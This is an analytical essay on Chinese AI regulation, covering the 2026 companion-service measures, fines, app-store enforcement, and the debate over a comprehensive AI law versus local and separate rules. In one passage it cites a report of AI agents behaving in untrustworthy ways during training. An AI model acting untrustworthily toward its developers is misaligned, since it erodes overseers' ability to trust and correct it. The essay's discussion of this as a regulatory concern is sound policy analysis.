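The new measures add to the earlier ones, so companion providers must still meet the filing, labelling and training-data duties of 2022 and 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The new text does not mention services run from abroad, so it seems narrower in that respect than the generative AI measures, which allow the CAC to have such services blocked.

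董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the companion measures for defining their central concepts loosely and leaving the position of the different companies behind a service unclear. They also think the standard for identifying vulnerable users is too narrow, and want regulators to consider a user's mental state. Leaving that out seems a serious gap in rules about emotional dependence, because a depressed 30-year-old may be at greater risk than a pensioner in good mental health.

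The CAC published the seventh item, draft rules on digital humans such as virtual presenters and AI actors, for comment in April 2026. The draft would require a "digital human" notice to stay on screen throughout, and providers would have to delete a virtual person if the real person it was based on withdrew consent. The industry ministry issued a plan for humanoid robot standards around the same time.

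### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

One provision on AI does have the rank of law. On 28 October 2025 the NPC Standing Committee added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), the article commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision.

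The article was added after the first review of the amendment, when some committee members, local authorities and members of the public asked for a response to the rapid growth of AI. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee recommended it in a report dated 24 October, four days before the vote.

Article 20 imposes no duty on companies and sets no penalty. The state is the subject of every verb in its first paragraph. Its practical value is probably that ministries can cite it when they write further rules on AI risk.

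Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) interpreted the amendment as a strategic shift away from a comprehensive AI law, which had stalled. That reading fits the State Council's plan for 2025 better than its plan for 2026.

For companies, the higher fines in the same amendment matter more than the AI article. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for ordinary network operators that neglect their cybersecurity duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million, which applies when the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million. The amendment also raised the fines for failing to remove prohibited content, which can apply to chatbot operators.

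### Launching a chatbot

Suppose a Chinese company trains a language model and wants to offer a free chatbot to the public.

The company's first duties arise during development. If the work may pose ethical risks, the company needs an ethics committee, and a chatbot that talks to millions of people could well count as a model able to steer public consciousness. The training data must come from lawful sources and not infringe intellectual property rights. To use personal information, the company needs consent or another legal ground. It must also write clear rules for data labelers, train them and spot-check their work. 解石坡 and colleagues advise keeping a register of each dataset's source and owner.

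The company carries out the security assessment before opening the service. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document titled *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* ("Basic security requirements for generative AI services"). The company must also complete what 解石坡 and colleagues call generative AI service filing or registration. Article 17 of the generative AI measures mentions only the assessment and the older algorithm filing, so the requirements in practice are more extensive than those the article lists. An app store must then check the paperwork and the labels before listing the app.

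The company has ten working days after the chatbot opens to make the algorithm filing, and must display its filing number once it has one. It must sign a service agreement with registered users, verify their identities where they can publish content, and label what the chatbot generates. It must also tell the public who the service is for and what it is meant to do, and take steps to keep minors from relying on it too much.

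Once the service is running, the company must stop any illegal content the chatbot produces, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report the incident. It must handle complaints and delete personal data on a valid request, and it must not unlawfully keep records that identify users. Inspectors can ask it to explain the sources and labelling of its training data and how its algorithms work.

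If the company adds a character that remembers the user's troubles and offers comfort, the chatbot probably becomes a companion service. The company then needs a new assessment before it launches the feature, even with only a thousand users. It must collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. It may not offer a virtual partner or relative to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion features. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user of the time. If a user clearly threatens suicide, the company must intervene and inform the guardian or emergency contact.

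Two of the companion duties conflict with the company's commercial interest. When a user asks to leave, the character must end the conversation without prolonging it. The company also needs separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from the chats, although intimate conversations are exactly the kind of data that could improve the companion.

The penalty depends heavily on which duty the company neglects. If it never files its algorithm, the fine is at most 100,000 yuan. If it breaks a companion rule that no higher-ranking text covers, the maximum is also 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the breach endangers someone's life or health and harm results. If the chatbot spreads prohibited information and the company fails to stop it, keep records and report it, Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law applies. The maximum fine is then 500,000 yuan, rising to 2 million in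 serious cases and 10 million where the consequences are particularly grave. Officials can also close the app and fine the managers responsible.

A company that lets banned political content circulate can therefore be fined 50 times as much as a company whose companion character contributes to a user's death. The agencies that wrote the companion measures may not have considered this ratio sensible, but they had little power to change it.

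### Enforcement through app stores

The rules require app stores to check for unregistered chatbots, so the authorities do not need to find every one themselves. Since January 2023, stores have had to verify the assessments and filings of synthetic media apps and remove or suspend those that break the rules. The companion measures impose the same duty.

On 31 July 2023, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed in China and referred them to the synthetic media provisions. The generative AI measures took effect two weeks later.

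This is good evidence that the rules can keep products off the market without a fine or a court case. For a small developer, losing a place in the store is worse than a penalty of 100,000 yuan. The episode is weaker evidence about large companies, which can put a chatbot on their own website or inside an app that the store would hesitate to remove. It also involved services built around a foreign product. The operator mentioned a licence from the industry ministry, which the synthetic media provisions do not require, so some of the apps may have failed an older licensing requirement for internet services rather than an AI rule.

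For companion services, provincial offices of the CAC must review the assessment reports every year. They can order a company that skipped its assessment to carry one out, and inspect its premises if necessary. Several agencies can also summon the head of a company whose service poses a considerable risk. These are easy ways to get compliance from companies that want good relations with the government, but they are less effective against a company that expects to earn more from the feature than it would be fined.

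### The limit on ministries' fines

The fines of 100,000 and 200,000 yuan in the companion measures are the highest that ministries may normally set. The State Council set these limits in *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on carrying out the revised Administrative Penalty Law.

If a law or an administrative regulation sets a fine for some conduct, a departmental rule must stay within the limits of that fine. If neither exists and the need is urgent, a department may set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or about US$14,300 at the rate the Library of Congress used. The maximum is 200,000 yuan if the conduct affects people's lives, health or financial security and has harmful consequences. In both cases, the fine may not exceed what laws and regulations impose for similar conduct. A higher fine needs the State Council's approval.

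In 2024, the State Council issued further guidance on fines in regulations and rules (*国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见*), but the 2026 companion measures still kept the 2021 amounts.

These fines may deter a small company, but they are trivial for one that can afford to train a large model, unless complying with the order to correct the fault costs far more. The legislature, however, could raise the highest fine for ordinary operators under the Cybersecurity Law twentyfold in a single vote. An AI law could likewise raise fines for skipped assessments or unsafe AI companions, and link them to a company's turnover.

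The State Council also treats ministries' fines as temporary. Once a departmental rule has been in force for some time, a department that still needs the fine and thinks it belongs in higher-ranking legislation is to promptly request a law or an administrative regulation. The recommendation provisions had been in force for nearly five years by December 2026. Zhi Zhenfeng's proposal to move algorithm registration and safety assessment into higher-ranking legislation is close to the procedure in the notice.

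Suspending a service is harsher than a fine, and its legal basis is less certain. The revised Administrative Penalty Law, set out beside the old text in *《行政处罚法》新旧条文对照表*, defines a penalty as punishment that reduces someone's rights or adds to their obligations. Departments may create warnings, public criticism and limited fines on their own authority, but not orders to close a business. The State Council has told them not to disguise penalties as other measures. But the generative AI measures allow officials to suspend a service where the law has no relevant provision. An agency could argue that suspension removes a danger and is not a punishment. A statute that expressly granted the power to suspend services would settle the question.

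### Duties, data and damages

The Legislation Law also limits ministries. Their departmental rules may add to people's obligations or reduce their rights only on the basis of a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. This is why each set of AI rules opens with a list of statutes.

贾维恒 and 龙继伟 (2026) explain in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that, with no statute on AI, the CAC had to base the draft companion measures on other laws. The draft named eight laws and regulations, from the Civil Code to the rules on internet information services. The final text names four, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and the online protection of minors. These four provide a clear basis for parental consent and secure chat records. It is harder to see which of them requires a company to remind an adult every two hours how long a conversation has lasted, or to obtain an adult's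 emergency contact. The Cybersecurity Law's new AI article helps a little because it calls for stronger safety supervision, but it does not mention what companies owe their users.

Ministries also have no authority over one another. Four agencies signed the recommendation provisions, seven the generative AI measures and ten the ethics measures, and each kept authority over its own field. The CAC coordinates, but it cannot tell the health authorities how to approve a medical chatbot. Under the companion measures, a service that gives health or financial advice must also satisfy the regulators of those fields. Officials are removing the overlap one piece at a time, for example by exempting some projects from a second ethics review. A law could name a lead agency and settle which approval counts. The State Council is above all the ministries involved, so it could do the same through an administrative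 regulation, which would be quicker than a law.

Copyright in training data is a harder case. The generative AI measures forbid developers to infringe intellectual property rights, but do not specify whether copying a novel to train a model is an infringement. If it is, every developer needs licences for an enormous number of works; otherwise, authors have no claim to payment for the copying. No ministry can resolve this by rule, because an exception for training would take away a right that authors have under the Copyright Law. The State Council could create an exception without the legislature, because the Copyright Law allows exceptions in administrative regulations as well as in other laws. It would have to choose between AI developers and publishers, and officials who want to promote both industries have some reason to put that off.

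Civil liability is the area that most clearly needs the legislature. When a chatbot's bad advice injures someone, the fines in the AI rules go to the state, not to the injured person. The rules let regulators punish the provider as a "producer" of content, but they don't specify how a court should divide the loss between the company that trained the model, the company that built the app and the user who ignored a warning, or who has to prove that the model was at fault. Judges have to work this out from the Civil Code and other general statutes. The Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for statutes, so the State Council could not create a new liability system for AI on its own. The NPC or its Standing Committee would have to do it, in an AI law or by amending an existing one.

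## One comprehensive law or many separate rules

The legislature could settle who pays when AI causes harm by adding a few articles to the Civil Code, much as it added one on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It would not need to pass a separate AI law. People who agree that China needs new statutes on AI can therefore still disagree about whether it needs a single law for the whole field.

A comprehensive law would apply to all AI techniques and uses. The alternative is what Chinese officials call "small, fast and agile" (小快灵) law-making. Each text deals with one problem in a limited number of articles, so drafters can finish it quickly and revise it later without changing the others. The measures on AI companions are a typical example.

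"Small" refers to a text's scope, not its legal rank. Officials also apply it to statutes, such as the 32-article law against food waste that the NPC Standing Committee passed in 2021. China could have five narrow AI laws, or one broad State Council regulation and no AI law. Several arguments for a comprehensive law support only higher-ranking rules, which narrow statutes would provide just as well.

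Officially, the government wants both a comprehensive law and separate legislation. The NDRC's November statement, as 覃建行 reported it, presented them as two parts of one programme. The order remains in dispute, since the comprehensive law could come early and guide the separate rules, or come late and draw on them.

### The case for waiting

The case for waiting has four premises:

1. AI changes faster than lawmakers can revise a statute.
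2. Uses of AI differ so much that separate rules fit them better than general ones.
3. Local regulations, court cases and pilot schemes will supply the experience that a good national law needs.
4. The existing rules can handle the urgent problems in the meantime.

Yao Xu, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, objects to a comprehensive law mainly because AI changes so quickly. In Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), an interview with Southern People Weekly, Yao argues that the wider effects of something new may take ten years to become visible, after which even a strict law usually meets little resistance. Yao thinks AI moves too quickly to wait that long, and that a hurried law may not keep up. Yao calls a comprehensive law "by no means the best path" and would adjust the existing rules in small,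 quick steps. One candidate for adjustment is the filing system, which nearly 800 models had been through by May. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, also thinks the time is not fully ripe for a comprehensive law, partly because law responds to technology late and only to a limited extent.

Supporters of a law reply that it can leave the fast-changing details to lower-ranking rules. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that where lawmakers cannot yet settle a question, the law should state only a principle and leave room to add the rest. Zhou's essay is in Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a set of short essays by eight scholars. The legislature can also act quickly when it wants to, as it did in November 2026 when it amended 15 laws with a single decision. Ministries have used their speed mostly to add rules, and companies still have to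 comply with the oldest ones as well as the newer ones.

Two other contributors to the 2024 essays, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, denied that speed was still a problem. They thought the risks of AI had become fairly stable, because more powerful systems had not produced effects far beyond what lawmakers had imagined. That argument has held up poorly. In October 2026, *AI立法地方探路* (张舒宁, 张璇 and 李晓玲, 2026), a report for the newsweekly 瞭望 ("Outlook"), argued for making algorithms easier to explain, citing recent disclosures of AI agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training, a problem few lawmakers had in mind in the spring of 2024.

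The premise about differing uses comes from Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhi told 法治日报 that industries vary too much for general rules to be precise, and that a law meant to cover them all may end up as a set of empty principles. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, objects in similar terms to calls for early, strict and all-round regulation, arguing that they treat AI as uniform and ignore how its abilities differ by stage and setting.

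Most supporters of a comprehensive law accept the point about uses. Cheng Ying, of a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote in the 2024 essays that the law should be "coarse rather than fine" and leave self-driving cars and medical AI to legislation for those industries. Zheng Zhifeng, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, expects the law to leave many gaps, as even the Civil Code does, and does not think it should settle questions such as property rights in data. But the more a law leaves out, the more likely it is to become what Zhi warns against. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, which places no duties on companies, is already such a text.

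The fourth premise is weaker than Zhi suggests. Zhi says the separate rules have solved problems with algorithms, generative AI and the misuse of facial recognition. But in the same interview, Zhi calls the rules on data the part of the system that is most inadequate and most constrains the industry. Zhi also lists liability for harm and the fit between AI and intellectual property among the "key gaps". The rules may be handling the problems that ministries have the power to handle, but ministries do not have that power over liability.

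### Europe as a warning and a model

Yao's main example is the European Union's AI Act, a general law adopted in 2024. Yao calls it cautionary because the EU is still arguing over how to apply the act's rules on high-risk uses. In May 2026, Yao predicted that later adjustments would be extremely difficult.

Less than three months later, on 27 July 2026, an EU amendment to the law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned "nudification" apps from 2 December. The EU therefore changed a comprehensive law in about eight months and used it to deal with one narrow, recent problem, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction. But the EU also had to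 postpone central duties before they had ever applied, which supports Yao's broader view that it legislated too early.

Yao also warns against copying the EU's AI Act. Many countries modelled their privacy laws on the EU's data protection regulation, and by the time they finished, the EU was having doubts about its own rules. China would run the same risk if it copied the Act now. Borrowing single ideas would be much less risky, and Yao thinks the Act's method of sorting AI by risk is worth trying.

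Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, draw a more favourable lesson from Europe. They list five faults in China's AI legislation, including unclear aims and no clear regulator, and recommend a law with a general part and special parts. They also want a defined safety minimum, so that officials do not treat every question about AI as a security matter. They discuss how to build a law but do not address Yao's point about when to pass one.

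Foreign examples also go out of date. In 2024, Cheng Ying argued for lighter duties on most models, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed disclosure duties only on the most powerful ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Cheng's Japanese example has lasted better, but it does not help the case for an AI law. Cheng wanted China's AI law to loosen copyright limits on training data and wrote that Japan had freed such data from copyright law. Japan did create a broad exception, though it does not apply to uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright holder. Japan put this exception in its Copyright Act years before it had any law on AI, and China could also add one to its copyright law without passing an AI law.

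### Zhi Zhenfeng's three conditions

Zhi does want a unified AI law eventually. When 法治日报 asked when the time would be right, Zhi said it depended on how well lawmakers understood three things:

- the inherent patterns by which AI develops and changes;
- how industries use AI in practice, so that the law regulates the right things with appropriate force;
- how current AI rules and supervision work.

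China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English digest of the interview, describes China as moving toward a national law "once the necessary conditions are in place", but leaves out the conditions. In the Chinese text, Zhi indicates that lawmakers must first understand enough, but does not explain how anyone would know that they did.

The condition about AI's development is the most troublesome. If lawmakers have to understand where the technology is going, they may never be ready, since even the people building it are often surprised. The Standing Committee did not wait for the app economy to stabilize before it passed the Personal Information Protection Law. The condition could also be read more loosely, as requiring lawmakers to know only which features of AI are likely to last. For example, a rule on who compensates an injured user does not depend much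 on how the next model works.

The condition about current rules is easier to check. If the review of past AI governance that the NDRC promised in November were published, outsiders could see which rules the government considered worth keeping. Without the published review, outsiders have to rely on officials' word that the conditions are not yet ripe.

Zhi gave no date for the unified law. The priorities listed in the interview cover the next three to five years, and Zhi would pursue the current ones within the existing framework of separate legislation, which suggests little urgency. Some of these priorities, such as clearer liability, would still require action by the legislature. Zhi's programme would therefore bring several statutes or amendments first and a unified law later. That is closer to the position of people who want an AI law now than the phrase "separate rules" suggests.

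### The order Wang Hongyu proposed

Wang Hongyu's views carry more weight than a scholar's because Wang works in the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. According to Geopolitechs, officials need the commission's approval to give a speech like the one Wang gave in July 2024, so the speech effectively represented the commission's position.

Wang wanted lawmakers and courts to start by interpreting existing law flexibly, for example on whether training a large model counts as fair use of copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council could legislate with authorisation on particular uses of AI, as they had for connected vehicles. If an urgent problem was holding the industry back, the legislature could pass a "small, fast and agile" law or amend an existing one. A general AI law would cover only common, basic questions and would have to fit the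 existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If AI led to serious crime, lawmakers should consider adjusting the criminal law.

This order follows from Wang's view of the risks. Wang acknowledged problems with liability, data, ethics and intellectual property but warned against exaggerating them, saying that China could lose its competitive position through too much concern for safety. Wang used the slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity, and cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Many people blame the act for holding back the British car industry.

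The Red Flag Act was burdensome but not comprehensive. Parliament wrote it for one kind of machine and one kind of danger, so it was rather small and agile by Chinese standards. Its example is an argument against strict rules of any scope, and it applies less to a general AI law with light duties than to a strict rule for a single use.

In the same period, MLex summed up the legislature's approach as "tolerant, cautious and gradual" and reported that Wang saw a need to build more consensus. The editors of the 2024 essays described a similar lack of consensus among scholars. Most by then favoured speeding up AI legislation, but they still disagreed about its aims, structure and particular rules.

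Wang returned to the subject in an article in the spring of 2026. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that Wang's article signals new priorities but remains consistent with the earlier thinking. MLex describes Wang as a division chief in the research office, whereas reports in 2024 called Wang the office's head, so the article may carry somewhat less authority than the speech seemed to. Geopolitechs concluded from the speech that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years, and nearly two and a half years later China has not enacted one.

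### The case for acting sooner

Those who want a law soon complain that separate rules overlap, rank too low and leave gaps.

The best evidence of overlap comes from Cheng Ying, who wrote that companies commonly struggled to tell where the assessment of a large model ended and the ethics review began, and that the two partly repeated each other. Cheng wanted an AI law to establish one system of assessment and name the agencies in charge. Zhou Hui used the idiom "nine dragons managing the water", which describes a field with many regulators and nobody responsible for the whole. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, thinks China has both duplication and gaps because its scattered rules have no common purpose, and proposes a dedicated AI law designed to build public trust.

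Cheng did not name the companies or say how many there were, so the complaint shows that the problem existed in 2024 but not how large it was. Opponents of a single law can also reply that the government is already removing the overlap, for example between ethics reviews and CAC filings. But it can do this only where somebody has noticed the overlap and the agencies agree to give something up. Until then, small companies probably bear most of the burden. Cheng found that they generally knew little about the rules and warned that identical duties for all companies could favour large competitors.

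The two sides hardly disagree about the legal rank of the existing rules. Zhou complained that it was too low, which limited the rules' scope and means of enforcement. Zhi also wants to raise the rank of some of them, and a narrow statute on filing and safety assessment would satisfy both scholars on this point. The complaint about rank therefore strongly supports new legislation but gives little reason to put all of it in one law.

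Gaps in the existing rules are a better reason for a general law. Han Xuzhi, of East China University of Political Science and Law, pointed out in the 2024 essays that the main AI rules cover services and not products because the CAC, which wrote them, has a limited remit. Surgical robots and self-driving cars are products, so those rules were unlikely to deal with them properly. Other ministries can regulate them one by one, but then each new use has no rules of its own until a ministry writes some. Chinese companies were offering AI companions years before the measures on them took effect in July 2026. A general law would give every new use some minimum duties from the first day.

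Supporters of waiting could answer that such a minimum would have to be vague to cover uses nobody has thought of yet. That is fair, but vague duties can still be useful. Courts apply the Civil Code's general negligence rules to new technology without a special statute. An AI law could similarly require anyone who offers an AI system to take reasonable care to test it.

Some calls for AI legislation leave open whether there should be one law or several. Shi Jianzhong, a vice president of China University of Political Science and Law and a government adviser, argued for moving AI legislation forward in an article that appeared on 24 December 2025, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). Shi wrote about legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, an official phrase that could equally mean several laws. The article came too late to influence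 the 2026 plan of the Standing Committee's chairpersons, who approved it in principle the same day.

NPC deputies have repeatedly proposed an AI law, but people from particular industries tend to ask for narrower changes. At the March 2025 annual session, Wu, a deputy head of the China Writers Association, wanted clearer copyright standards for AI (Cao, 2025, *Guardrails needed for AI growth*). Zhong, of the appliance maker Midea, wanted better laws against fake AI-generated content. Amending existing laws would be enough to meet both requests.

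### Dai Xin's framework law

Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, spoke to 法治日报 alongside Zhi and proposed a two-layer law that would avoid some of these difficulties. An "issue framework" would guide or require everyone in the AI industry to consider certain social values and rights. A "governance framework" would determine which body decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

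Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot that interprets medical scans. Under the issue framework, it might have to consider whether the system works equally well for women and men and what happens to patients' data. The governance framework would establish whether the health authorities or the CAC decides on the launch, what the company has to submit, and how it can challenge a refusal. Neither framework would specify an acceptable error rate, but the health authorities could set one and change it when better systems appeared.

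This answers the objection about speed, because the law would contain little that new technology could make obsolete. It also answers much of the objection about empty principles. A provision that gives one agency the final decision on medical chatbots is general, but it has practical consequences from the day it comes into force. Dai would add minimum safety requirements, some room for companies to experiment, and clear routes to compliance for data, models and applications.

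The State Council could do some of this by administrative regulation, but a law would be more secure. The State Council has no authority over the courts or the legislature, and later statutes could override its regulations.

The proposed framework law would consist largely of decisions about which agency is in charge, so the departments might take years to negotiate it, even if it were short. A long law that left the agencies' powers unchanged could well be easier to pass.

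Dai did not say that China should pass the law immediately and, like Zhi, thinks well of the existing tools, many of which regulators first developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. The two differ mainly in emphasis, with Zhi describing what lawmakers need to learn before writing a general law and Dai what such a law should do.

Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, made a similar proposal two years earlier in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), which recommends a law in the style of "general provisions" that lawmakers would improve step by step. The NPC took this approach with civil law, passing the general provisions in 2017 and the complete Civil Code in 2020. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence 'Law(s)' in China*, also argue for legislating in phases, with an emphasis on flexibility and consistency across sectors. A phased law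 would make the choice between acting and waiting less stark, because the legislature could pass the parts people agree on and postpone the rest.

### Local regulations as a test

Zhi expects local legislation to provide experience for a national law. Cities have regulated AI since 2022, so there is some evidence on whether it does.

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first two local AI regulations within a month of each other. At least eight other places had drafts under way by mid-October 2026, according to 张舒宁 and colleagues.

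| Place | Stage in mid-October 2026 | A provision of wider interest |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | In force since 1 November 2022 | Assessment before launch for high-risk uses; disclosure and later checks for the rest |
| Shanghai | Passed on 22 September 2022 | The same division by risk |
| Guangzhou | Third reading expected soon | Ban on self-driving and medical systems without an effective safety intervention mechanism |
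| Jiangsu | At first reading | Right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions in fields such as health and finance |
| Nanjing | At first reading | Limited trials for new technology with uncertain risks |
| Suzhou | At first reading | Separate articles on AI in fields such as robotics, medicine and farming |
| Wuxi | At first reading | Duty of generative AI providers to prevent illegal output |
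| Xiamen | At first reading | AI advisers stationed with users to help them find applications |
| Hangzhou | First reading expected soon | Disclosure of the basic logic of algorithms that help officials make decisions |
| Guangdong | First reading expected soon | Support for the "token economy", trade in AI services measured in units of text |

All of these are primarily industrial policy. Shenzhen's regulation, *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), has seven chapters, and only one is about governance. The other substantive chapters cover research, infrastructure, new applications and support for companies. Nanjing's draft has 62 articles in seven chapters, one of them on safety. *《南京市人工智能产业发展和创新应用促进条例（草案）》进入审议* (薛玲, 2026) covers the draft's first reading. City officials explained that Nanjing's AI industry was too weakly connected to traditional industries and had too few applications and too little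 infrastructure, but did not mention anyone harmed by AI.

The most useful finding so far comes from Shenzhen, whose regulation requires the government to publish lists of tasks for which AI is wanted. Members of the city's legislature later inspected how the regulation was working and found that officials had to some extent concentrated on publishing the lists and neglected getting the applications into use. They recommended changes, which the city adopted in later policies. This is the kind of learning Zhi has in mind, and it gives national lawmakers a reason not to treat published lists as a measure of success.

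But the finding is about promotion. An official of the Shenzhen legislature also told 瞭望 that AI was producing clear results in public services and the courts, but gave no figures. Neither statement is evidence of whether assessing high-risk systems before launch prevented any harm, or of what it cost companies. After more than four years, the oldest local regulation has produced little public evidence on the questions that divide people over a national law, partly because Shenzhen and Shanghai legislated just before chatbots became popular.

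The newer drafts cover risk more fully. Jiangsu's would give people the right to an explanation they can understand when an algorithmic decision affects them in public administration, health care, finance or justice. Hangzhou's would instead make providers assess the fairness of their algorithms and tell users in general terms how they work. It would also have officials guard against companies using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. *广州拟为人工智能立法* (曹子味 and 郭思琦, 2026) describes a Guangzhou draft that would ban causing AI to generate false information, alongside a centre to help developers with filing and testing.

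Wen Yuheng, of China University of Political Science and Law, sees the similarities between the eight places' drafts as a sign of consensus that national lawmakers can use. The similarities are weaker evidence than they appear, because the drafts draw on the same sources. They incorporate the same national rules on filing, labels and ethics review, and several follow the division by risk that Shenzhen and Shanghai introduced. The drafts would therefore be similar whether or not the rules work.

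The differences are more informative. If Jiangsu's right to an explanation and Hangzhou's self-assessment both become law, regulators could compare the two on how many people complain, how often companies change a decision, and how much compliance costs.

### What could carry over to national law

Some local provisions would transfer easily to national law. Neither a right to an explanation nor a limited trial for technology whose risks are unclear depends on the size of the territory. The Guangzhou ban on self-driving systems without a safety intervention mechanism would make at least as much sense nationally, because cars also drive outside the city.

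Shanghai's definition of AI would not suit a national law. The city's regulation, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), defines AI as using computers, or machines they control, to simulate and extend human intelligence, perceive the environment, and acquire and use knowledge to get the best result. Han Xuzhi warned that a definition based on simulating intelligence could cover many ordinary automated systems. This does little harm in a regulation that mainly offers support, because a few extra companies qualify for help, but in a national law with fines, the same wording could impose safety duties on the maker of a route planner.

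Promotion measures would also work differently in a national law. Guangzhou's draft offers AI specialists help with housing and medical care, and companies cheap computing power and flexible land leases. Part of the benefit to Guangzhou comes from attracting people and companies from other Chinese cities. A national law cannot reproduce that part, because those moves produce no net gain for the country. Cities that compete for AI companies also have a reason to impose only light duties on them, so local experiments are likely to reveal more about subsidies than about strict safety rules.

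Local law also adds to the overlap that worries companies. Guangdong invited comments on its provincial draft in September (陈海敏, 2026, *构建人工智能发展制度框架*), while Guangzhou was close to finishing its own. A developer in Guangzhou may soon have to follow national, provincial and city texts on AI, although much of their content will be the same. As a special economic zone, Shenzhen can depart from national laws as long as it respects their basic principles. Ordinary cities cannot, so they may be unable to adopt a rule that works in Shenzhen.

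Local lawmakers and scholars who spoke to 瞭望 did not think local regulations could replace a national law. They wanted national rules on responsibility for AI, citizens' rights and matters that cross regional borders. They wanted a statute to establish that AI is not a legal person and to divide responsibility among the companies that provide a system, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it. They also wanted rules on intellectual property in training data. Basic civil law and copyright are national, so no city can test different answers to these questions, and waiting for local experience will not help lawmakers decide them.

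Court cases are more useful there, and Chinese courts are hearing a growing number of AI disputes. But judges see a problem only after somebody has suffered a loss and sued, so their decisions can guide a law on compensation much better than one on testing before launch.

If most of the draft local regulations pass in 2027 and inspectors need a year or two of practice to judge them, the first comparisons will be available around 2029. The current Standing Committee's term ends in early 2028, so waiting for those comparisons would leave the AI law to the next committee.

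## Fostering innovation while guarding against risks

Whether China passes one AI law or several, the drafters will have to both foster technological innovation and guard against potential risks, the two aims in He Rong's statement. These aims conflict when a rule that reduces a risk also delays a product, and the official formula, "ensure both development and security", does not establish which should take priority.

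### Development and security

The formula is part of China's national security policy. In May 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"). One chapter's title refers to strengthening security through development and pursuing development within security, and its first heading calls for a "dynamic balance" between them. The paper ranks some kinds of security above others. Another heading puts political security first, and the first item on the paper's list of things to protect is the Party's rule and the socialist system.

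The Chinese word 安全 means both security against enemies and safety from accidents. Officials can therefore put a foreign spy's use of AI and a malfunctioning model under the same heading, and a translator has to pick one English word for both. As a result, "AI safety" in a translated document may refer to political rumours.

Chinese leaders maintain that fostering innovation and guarding against risks support each other. The NDRC spokesperson's comparison of AI to a "thousand-li horse" came from Xi Jinping's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), adds that making AI safe and controllable does not mean putting it in shackles. That is often true, since a hospital, for example, is more likely to buy a diagnostic system that has passed a demanding test. It is less true for a company that spends three months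 testing a model while a competitor releases one.

### What "healthy development" covers

Both legislative plans for 2026 state that the purpose of AI legislation is "healthy development", but neither defines the phrase, so readers have to infer its meaning from how officials use it.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, has a chapter on building a "healthy and well-organized" environment for digital development, in Euclera's translation. The chapter covers property rights in data, algorithm registration, fair treatment of workers on online platforms and international cooperation. In it, the government promises to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Elsewhere in the plan, the government promises "healthy development" of the property and stock markets, so the phrase is evidently not specific to AI. It seems to mean growth without disorder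 that the government later has to clean up.

Disorder on the internet includes speech. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Mei Danowski of the research firm Natto Thoughts links the goal of a "healthy" cyberspace to official campaigns against misinformation, online abuse and other content that regulators dislike.

Local governments use the phrase "healthy and orderly development" mainly to promote growth. The Chongqing municipal government opens its AI plan of 31 July 2026, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, with it. By 2030, the government wants the city's core AI-related industries to exceed 250 billion yuan and adoption of new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 90%. It also wants a "basically" complete safety governance system by then, but sets no numerical target for it. The plan lists "safe and controllable"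 last among the six features the city wants its AI development to have.

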